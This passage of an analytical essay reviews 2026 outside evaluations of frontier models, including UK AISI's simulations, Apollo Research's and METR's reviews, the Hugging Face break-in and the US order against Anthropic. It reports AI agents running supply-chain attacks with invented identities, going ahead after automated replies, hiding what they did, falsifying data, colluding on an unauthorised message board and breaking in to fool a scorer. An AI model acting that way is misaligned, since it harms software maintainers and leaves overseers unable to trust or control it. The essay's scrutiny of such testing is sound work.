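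The Critical rating also rested largely on OpenAI's own work. In one exercise, its experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents and use the web. After 29 hours it broke into a build that turned out to lack some of the normal protections, and after another 12 hours it broke into the official release. In a second exercise, it started from an ordinary user's account and took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI withheld the names of both products because their users might still be exposed, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

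Irregular, the commercial security firm, was less alarmed. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system. It solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. For Astra's browser attack, Irregular had switched off the sandbox that would normally contain the damage.

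OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to *hardened* systems, so the company could have cited Irregular's results to support a lower rating. It relied instead on its own evidence, which was more worrying. Irregular tested without public internet access, whereas OpenAI's experts allowed access, which may explain part of the difference. The case shows that a developer can find more worrying evidence than an outside tester does, and not play it down.

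The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later found more support for OpenAI's rating. AISI built a practice company network that had passed a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models broke through it with their cyber safeguards off. But AISI published this on 1 December, almost three months after Astra's release.

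### The simulated attacks

AISI got its most troubling result before the launch. AISI wanted to know whether Astra would attack other people's software if the model got stuck on a cybersecurity test, because several companies' models had recently done something similar in real life.

AISI put Astra in a simulated test that was hard to pass, where earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. Other language models simulated the computer and the internet, producing a plausible response to each command, so Astra could not reach any real system. AISI also turned off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block harmful hacking, which showed what the model would attempt if nothing stopped it.

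In a supply-chain attack, the attacker corrupts software that other people's systems depend on. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra typically chose an outside open-source project, wrote malicious code for it and invented people to submit the code for review. Sometimes it sent harmless contributions first to build trust, or used fake accounts to argue against accurate security warnings.

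Astra asked for permission 81% of the time. The only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and 27% of the time Astra went ahead after receiving nothing else. In some of these runs, it had noted in its reasoning that no human had written the reply.

OpenAI and AISI published different rates for this behaviour, and the highest is 130 times the lowest:

| Published | Condition | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
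|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September, by OpenAI | Instructions don't mention internet access | 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) | not given |
| 3 September, by OpenAI | Instructions rule out internet access | 2 of 500 (0.4%) | not given |
| 28 September, by AISI, as reported by Constantin | Full attacks in the main comparison | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| Same | Ten scenarios most likely to provoke attacks | 26 of 50 (52%) | not given |
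| Same | Those ten scenarios, with clearer limits | 4 of 49 (8.2%) | not given |

Most of the spread reflects the conditions. Astra attacked much less often when its instructions set clear limits, and much more often in scenarios chosen because they provoked attacks. That leaves the gap between 12.0% and 29.2%. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the institute states that it did this testing before the public release, so the higher figure doesn't mean that Astra got worse after launch. It is safest to use each rate only for the comparison that came with it. The September card gives the effect of ruling out internet access, and the later figures give the difference between Astra and Sol. (A third model, GPT-5.5, never completed an attack, though AISI gave it fewer tests.)

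None of these rates predicts how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use, because AISI deliberately chose a tempting situation and customers would have the classifiers switched on. Astra also often suspected that it was in a simulation, and sometimes correctly pointed out errors in it. The results would be much less worrying if it attacked only when it rightly believed that the targets were fake, but AISI could not settle this before the launch and was running further experiments. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, remained concerned because Astra also attacked targets "it stated were real". Other companies' models have attacked real systems after wrongly dismissing them as fake, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation is only partly reassuring.

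### What OpenAI did with the result

OpenAI released Astra, calling it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" on the launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. As evidence, OpenAI cited its own test, inspired by the Hugging Face attack. It had given models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a tempting but forbidden target in the surrounding test system. Astra never went after such targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so about half the time (OpenAI's documents give figures from 48% to 56%).

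Astra did far better than Sol at staying within its task in OpenAI's test, but considerably worse in AISI's. Both results could be right. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in training, and Astra may have learned to leave nearby test equipment alone but not strangers' software. This is a good argument for having outsiders design their own tests, since repeating OpenAI's would have given the same reassuring result of zero.

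OpenAI reported AISI's findings in the system card, with examples of the fake identities and malicious code. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a launch-day list of the seven most important things to know about Astra's safety, said the model was better at "staying within its authorized scope" and left out AISI's result. AISI's own report and the comparison with Sol came out 25 days later.

The version released to customers had substantial safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for Sol. With the ordinary safeguards, it completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit, compared with 92% when used by vetted security workers in the Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause an agent that seems to be exceeding its instructions. Because the monitor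 runs while the agent is working, OpenAI accepts that some harm could occur before the monitor pauses it.

This monitor addresses the same kind of behaviour that AISI found. But OpenAI describes it as a version of the system it already used internally and had strengthened after the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI would probably have launched with much the same protections if AISI had never tested the model. AISI's result may have influenced how strictly OpenAI set the monitor, but OpenAI has not attributed any particular change to that result.

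Releasing the model was defensible on this evidence, because AISI had tested a simulated situation with the blocking software off, and clearer instructions nearly eliminated the behaviour in one set of runs. But OpenAI could weigh the result against its own tests without needing anyone outside the company to agree with how it did so.

Apollo Research was in a weaker position. It had three days with a near-final version of Astra, and fast access with the model's reasoning visible for only two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, about half of all samples included a remark by Astra that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates gave no substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. A tester with three days and a model that often remarks on being tested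 can decline to reassure the public, as Apollo did, but has little hope of making a case for delay.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the releases that companies held back

Later that month OpenAI did stop a release. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that the company had dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had failed OpenAI's internal tests. According to the summary in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), it did not follow instructions closely enough, tried to hide what it had or hadn't done, and used outside tools and services beyond its assignment without asking.

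AISI had seen similar faults in the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which it found deceived people and exceeded its task more often than earlier models. OpenAI launched that model but cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after its own staff found these faults. The evidence may have differed in strength, since AISI's covered one narrow kind of simulated situation and OpenAI has published little about the tests that GPT-6.1 failed. Still, the most natural explanation is that OpenAI's leaders gave more weight to their own staff's tests than to an outsider's. AISI's earlier finding could have made them more willing to believe the bad results for GPT-6.1, but there is no public evidence that it did.

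The cancellation hurt OpenAI. The news broke the day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But the delay was fairly short. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, so customers waited between two and seven weeks longer for the next Astra than they would have under the original plan.

Anthropic has twice held back models on its own judgement. In April 2026 it decided that its new Mythos model was too dangerous to release to the public because of its hacking ability. It gave access only to the US government and a few dozen security firms and large technology companies, as described in HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). On 9 June it released a version with cybersecurity safeguards to the public as Fable 5.

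The second decision went further. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Outside reviewers had been criticising Anthropic's safeguards that autumn, which may have contributed to the change in attitude. But Anthropic presented the pause as its own choice, and it will decide for itself when the filters are good enough.

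Alfour's claim therefore holds up fairly well. Companies have delayed, restricted and cancelled frontier models over safety, which they might not have done without capability tests. But in the publicly known cases, the decisive evidence came from their own staff or from a real-world incident. Outside evaluators found flaws that companies then fixed, and added to the evidence on models whose release the company was already reconsidering. No outside evaluator is known to have made a company give up a release it still wanted.

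### Should the company be the one to decide?

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, written for the AI policy publication Transformer, Jackson (2026) praised OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 but thought it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. He argued that a company profits from having the best model on the market, and that its rivals may exploit any delay. In his view, a company that behaves responsibly now may not continue to, and its competitors may never do so. He also doubted OpenAI in particular, because it had repeatedly failed to contain its agents and had taken weeks to tell Australian officials about one breach. He wanted governments to have the power to assess models and decide whether they were safe enough to release.

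A reader replied that only OpenAI could decide not to release the model, because OpenAI had made it. That would be reasonable if the risks fell only on OpenAI and its customers. But the volunteers who maintain open-source software would suffer some of the harm if the monitor failed, and they never agreed to have Astra's agents near their projects.

Some people suspect that companies announce such cancellations to make their models sound powerful. Jackson thought this unlikely in OpenAI's case, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. His stronger point is that even if OpenAI was sincere, outsiders had to take its word for what the tests showed and how it would repair the model.

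His proposal depends on officials deciding well. Legislators have since considered several bills that would give officials a say, but the US government had already intervened in a release three months earlier, using powers Congress created for export control.

### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting the models or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees. The order did not forbid Americans to use the models. Anthropic still shut them off for all customers to make sure it complied, according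 to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* repeats a timeline that an anonymous source gave Axios. According to the source, officials contacted Anthropic at 1 p.m. and told it to withdraw the models because of a national security threat, which they did not specify. The formal letter had arrived by 5.30 p.m.

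The government said it acted because it believed someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Its letter gave no details, according to The Standing (2026). Anthropic said the technique exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It disputed that this justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Outsiders cannot tell who was right without seeing the government's evidence.

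A person close to Anthropic told reporters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before the launch and had received approval to deploy it, the Miami Herald reported. The account comes from Anthropic's side, but if it is accurate, a government evaluation helped to clear the model, and officials overrode the result within days because of something they had learned elsewhere. A new jailbreak could be a good reason to do that, since no test before a launch can try every attack.

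The June order is harder to interpret because Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the administration over military uses of its models, including domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Some critics saw the order as further retaliation. Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reports that people who want more AI regulation and people who want less both objected to it. By the end of June, Commerce had authorised Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners.

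The order is the clearest case in which somebody outside a company forced it to withdraw a frontier model, and it may have begun with an outside finding. If an independent tester reported the jailbreak, Alfour's claim would need a large exception. The government has not disclosed its evidence, so it is impossible to establish whether one did, and Anthropic could not show that it had fixed the problem. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that Amodei had called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" two days before the order. Under a system like that, Anthropic might still have had to withdraw Fable 5, but it would have had a specific finding to answer.

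## What have outside reviewers found when they checked companies' own risk claims?

OpenAI was running the agents behind the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 itself, in a test, and some of them used an internal model that was not on sale. Keeping its models from customers would therefore not have prevented the attack, and a tester who checks each product shortly before launch would not have been involved. METR now spends much of its time judging a company's whole argument that its AI is safe, including how the company's own staff use and monitor it.

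### Why release may be the wrong checkpoint

METR argued in January 2025 that testing before deployment is not an adequate way to manage risk. Anthropic's first report on sabotage, published that October, helps to explain why. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists nine ways Anthropic considered that a model could help bring about a later catastrophe. Seven of them could happen entirely inside Anthropic. For example, the model might do deliberately poor safety research, hide weaknesses in code, corrupt its successors' training data, or copy itself out of the company. Only the other two, sabotage at other AI developers and in governments, require anyone outside Anthropic to be using the model.

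A capability test shows whether a model could do something dangerous. The risk also depends on whether training made the model likely to try and whether anyone would notice, and judging those requires evidence about the company. Apollo Research's four conditions for continuing safely reflect the same idea, since they cover training and internal use. By late 2025, METR (2025) had made risk assessment one of its three main lines of work, and it later assessed four companies together in its Frontier Risk Report.

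Release still matters for some dangers, because a public launch gives millions of people a chance to misuse a model, and a company can't take back weights it has published. A launch also sets a deadline for a decision, which reviews of a company's whole argument have not had. The case for these reviews is that outsiders should look earlier, but METR's reviews of Anthropic all came out when the models they covered were already in use.

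### The pilot review of October 2025

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) said that Anthropic wrote the report as practice for duties its safety policy might later impose. They concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. To support this, they made three general claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it could not dependably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it probably had no stable dangerous goals.

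METR spent just under ten weeks on the review. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, a critique by an internal team, and evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions METR had to make, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that it could compare their accounts, but managed to interview only one before publication.

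METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal "instinctively", without stating it in the written reasoning that monitors read. Training can encourage this, because a model that is penalised for reasoning about cheating may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning.

The safety argument relied on Anthropic's statement, in its checklist answers, that it had put a negligible amount of such pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three and nine, some of them new.

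METR had much less success verifying what Anthropic told it. It could not directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective compute used for Opus 4 exceeded that used for earlier models, and one interview is weak evidence of a company's honesty. The process worked because Anthropic cooperated, and a company that wanted to mislead its reviewers could probably have done so easily.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the missing incident

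The March 2026 review followed much the same procedure with a more capable model, and METR found the argument less convincing. It again accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. In the pilot, it had agreed or mostly agreed with all three general claims. This time it was "uncertain" about one of the four, the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

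METR disagreed with Anthropic on two major points. The company relied heavily on artificial scenarios to judge the model's behaviour, without analysing in depth whether the model recognised them as tests. It also offered very little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Its main evidence was a small survey of its employees, which METR doubted would reliably catch a worrying new ability.

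Anthropic and METR settled some smaller objections in private correspondence, though not always to Anthropic's advantage. Anthropic told METR that one set of sabotage experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at covert sabotage than the published scores indicated. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults. By 3 March Anthropic had revised the report, and METR expected the public version to reflect the revision.

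METR based part of its confidence on evidence from outside the report. It wrote that it would have been less sure of its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. This is reasonable evidence, but it came from the release itself, so reviewers could not have used it before launch.

In January, before the launch, an early version of Opus 4.6 had also gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test, though no one knew it yet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for such cases, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed this one. Staff found the missed transcripts in August, partly because they were assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR's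 statement that there had been "no major incidents" remains accurate because it was about public use, but it could reflect only incidents that Anthropic had found.

### The review of automated research

In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report in which Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research, in AI or any other field. METR had additional non-public material and some information from the previous review. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim.

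This judgement is harsher than anything in the two sabotage reviews, where METR found weak steps in arguments it accepted overall. It concerns only the argument, so the conclusion could still be true. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR wrote a second review to cover them. METR recommended the first review to readers because it assessed the report as Anthropic had originally submitted it, before METR helped to repair the reasoning.

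### "Far from adequate"

Anthropic's next report, which covered its models up to 15 July 2026, raised the company's own rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) from very low to low. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) outlines the argument that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment across all their behaviour is "very unlikely", and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder kinds of misalignment. Anthropic is less confident in its safeguards if the second claim is wrong, because it thinks they are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from a pervasively misaligned model.

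Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the section's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither. Its feedback led to minor changes in wording and method but did not change the conclusions.

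The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

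An invented calculation shows why the reason for a low rating matters so much. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things: that the model is misaligned (m), that it is capable enough to do serious covert harm (c), and that the safeguards fail (f). Then:

risk = m × c × f

With a 20% chance of misalignment, a 2% chance of sufficient ability and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail, the risk is 0.2%. If a better model raises the chance of sufficient ability to 40%, the risk becomes 4%, twenty times higher, even though the company is as careful as before. A low rating that depends on the model's limited ability therefore lasts only until the next big improvement in the models.

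Such a verdict could help legitimise Anthropic, because a newspaper could accurately report that an independent reviewer agreed with the company that the risk was low, and many readers would feel reassured. But a careless developer whose models had the same limits could have earned much the same rating, so the rating is weak evidence of whether Anthropic's safety work deserves trust. The rating also applied only up to a cut-off date three months before METR published its review on 20 October, and by publication Anthropic had released newer models.

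On balance, METR's review undermines Anthropic more than it endorses the company, at least for someone who reads past the first line. Anthropic deserves some credit for openness because it let METR publish the review when it could have stopped it, but that is no reason to think better of its monitoring.

Cotra, who works at METR, had warned a month earlier that talk of outsiders "verifying" and "auditing" safety was premature. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game those tests. If it has, a reviewer with complete access to the company's evidence could still be unable to rule out misalignment, and "far from adequate" may be the most anyone can honestly conclude for now.

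### How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

METR's next assessment was much more thorough. Over 11 weeks from August to October 2026, a small team studied whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team saw internal performance data, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to its unreleased models.

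METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

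Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and tell readers when a redaction affected a finding. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

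In the pilot, by contrast, METR had seen much less and Anthropic's redactions were small. With deeper access, METR saw more sensitive evidence, which Anthropic was less willing to publish. This made METR's judgement better informed but harder for outsiders to check. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

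The headlines were hardly an endorsement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summed up the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is broader than METR's estimate for well-defined tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded that "we are running out of time". (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

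Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what the estimate would imply for the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so if algorithms alone account for a doubling of overall progress, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Improving algorithms takes both labour (L) and compute for experiments (C). If the two matter equally, progress in algorithms is proportional to √(L × C), and making it two to three times faster without extra compute takes four to nine times the labour. After allowing for new ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimated a speed-up of very roughly ten times, surprisingly close to the figure of about twelve that Anthropic's staff had informally reported. But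 her calculation assumes that AI caused the acceleration, and Anthropic had redacted METR's reasons for believing that.

### Did the assessment change Anthropic's mind?

On 5 November, alongside the assessment, METR published a review of Anthropic's August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI. Cotra thought the company had crossed it by November.

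Five days later Anthropic announced, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, that it had met the threshold.

The order of events does not prove that METR forced Anthropic's admission. In an earlier version of the filing, from the same week as METR's report, Anthropic had already told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, so the admission went only slightly further. Anthropic also based the announcement on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, whereas METR had mostly measured past progress. METR's central estimate was almost exactly at the threshold, with a range that extended well to either side, so Anthropic could have cited the same work to justify waiting.

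METR may still have had some influence, perhaps before it published anything. Its team had been questioning Anthropic's staff for 11 weeks, and Anthropic had to read the findings to redact them. A company that knows an outsider is about to call a threshold "plausibly crossed" has a reason to declare it crossed first, or soon afterwards. Only Anthropic's internal records could show whether anyone there thought this way.

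### The investigation inside OpenAI

METR's August 2026 investigation at OpenAI examined the company's account of a past incident, the Hugging Face break-in. The Decoder reported that METR called for independent investigations of serious AI incidents about a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. OpenAI then agreed to let in a small team from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to answer seven questions. METR took no payment for the work.

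During their six days at OpenAI, the investigators received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work and unusually generous access to models for analysing them. They focused on the period from 7 to 13 July. The agreed scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and METR reported no important redactions beyond those it noted in the text. But the investigators also edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. In its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had said that OpenAI's review did not change the post's tone.

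The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them later joined the attack. OpenAI had said that its agents broke in to steal the solutions to a test, but the investigators concluded that they broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Storing the solutions more securely would not stop an agent that is trying to deceive the scorer.

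Outsiders had therefore corrected an important part of the company's explanation, which a capability test before release could not have done. The 91-page report spread quickly. According to Platformer, it and two other accounts of the attack started a debate about whether lawmakers should move faster on ways to control the pace of AI development. OpenAI could point to its openness in allowing the investigation, but the report was not evidence that its repairs would work, because the investigators had not examined them.

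## Do evaluations speed up AI development or the race between companies?

Critics worry that publishing evaluation results speeds up AI development. Developers might train their models on the evaluators' tasks or copy their techniques for getting more out of a model. High scores might attract investment and provoke competitors, and a reassuring result might lead a developer to end a delay. Evaluations can also produce details that could help rivals, which is why Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence about the speed of Anthropic's research. The best-documented effect is that results attract investors' attention, though the public evidence doesn't show how much they invested as a result.

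### Training for the test

Most of METR's original tasks are automatically scored software problems. Developers can use such problems for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies had explicitly targeted both fields, where software can easily check answers.

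This would probably have happened without METR, though it is also what one would expect if companies were training for METR's tests. Customers pay for good code, and developers can produce checkable programming problems in bulk. METR also keeps many of its tasks private, and when it tests an open-weight model on another company's servers, it uses only providers that keep none of the data.

A company could still build imitations of the tasks, and its models might then improve more on tests than in ordinary work. There is some sign of such a gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a test, so the gap doesn't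 prove that anyone trained for METR's suite. But if a company did, part of its effort went into raising the score rather than making the model more useful.

METR's newer tasks would be more worrying as training targets, because they involve the judgement needed to automate AI research. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff have to grade these designs by hand, which makes the task much harder to train on.

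### Techniques for getting more out of a model

Barnes worried in 2023 that her team might leak useful techniques, but much of the know-how now seems to come from the companies. When METR sets up a test, the agent software it chooses from includes Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

Evaluators sometimes get better performance from a model than its developer reports. For example, METR's score for a Claude Sonnet model was more than double Anthropic's. That could mean METR knew something Anthropic didn't, but Anthropic may just have put less effort into a safety test than into its products.

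Evaluators also publish general lessons. The UK institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got better at simulated attacks as it used more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes and that customers pay for. It was still improving at the institute's limit of 100 million tokens. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) relays Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders now have a strong reason to spend as much as possible on AI security reviews. The finding could increase sales for Anthropic and its rivals, but it taught them little about building models, because since 2024 they had been selling models that do better with more time to think.

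Smaller developers may gain more. In 2026 METR made Hawk, its software for running evaluations on a very large scale, available to anyone, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). A start-up could use Hawk to improve its agents, whereas OpenAI already has its own systems.

### The graph that investors watch

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR plots these horizons against models' release dates, and they have grown exponentially. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

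Few safety measurements are as famous as METR's time-horizon graph. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times profile of METR, describes Wall Street investors studying the graph for signs that the boom is fading or speeding up. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic "have fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores". A summary of the finance podcast Odd Lots' episode *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says investors widely use the graph to argue for buying into AI. Engineers and businesspeople constantly repost it, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction" to the idea that AI will matter a great deal. METR also benefits from this attention, and highlighted the Times profile in its progress report.

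The profile goes further and links hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on chips and data centres to hopes of keeping the graph's line rising, but it offers no evidence that the graph caused the spending. Investors could also see the companies' revenue and try the products themselves, and the profile notes that some people look to the graph to confirm what they already believe. No study seems to isolate the graph's effect on investment, though METR's delays in adding models to the graph might make one possible. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and METR added it to the graph on 8 May, so a researcher could look for a separate market reaction on each date.

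Thompson reports a warning from Sydney Von Arx of METR that "people are reading too much into the graph". Those people may include investors. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

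The trend looks more reliable than the individual time horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual human testers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning 27 hours into about 62 or 12.

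Some of METR's results are unfavourable to AI. In a randomised trial it published in 2025, software developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Sceptics cited the trial as proof that the AI boom was hype, though METR later estimated that the tools were by then making developers about 20% faster.

Impressive results can also frighten people. After METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all brought their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027. Even the forecaster who expected it soonest had previously given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The debate about legislation that followed METR's Hugging Face report is another example. Evidence of rapid progress can lead investors to expect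 a return and legislators to worry about how little time is left, and nobody knows which reaction has had the larger effect.

### The UK institute's test of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 AISI, a public evaluator with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, partly confirmed the company's claim that the model was exceptionally good at hacking. According to *That Mythos moment*, an article by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, governments felt they needed independent verification.

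AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the expert-level hacking challenges. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, whose 32 steps would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

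AISI qualified this result because its test network had no defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers before reaching the part that tested its skill with industrial systems.

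Willison wrote that the analysis "backs up Anthropic's claims", but did not mention the missing defenders. A government body had lent its credibility to a company's description of its product. But Anthropic had already won over its most important partners. *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* (McCann, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own description of the model was enough to bring Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business into Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for sharing the model with selected organisations. AISI's confirmation probably mattered more to officials and to companies that had doubted Anthropic. It also gave defenders a reason to act, and AISI used the announcement to tell organisations to install security updates and control who can log in.

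There is little sign that AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview spurred competitors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon joined Mythos Preview in substantially exceeding AISI's estimated trend, in which cyber ability doubled every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. But OpenAI had probably done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before AISI published anything about Mythos.

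### Christiano's case for sharing

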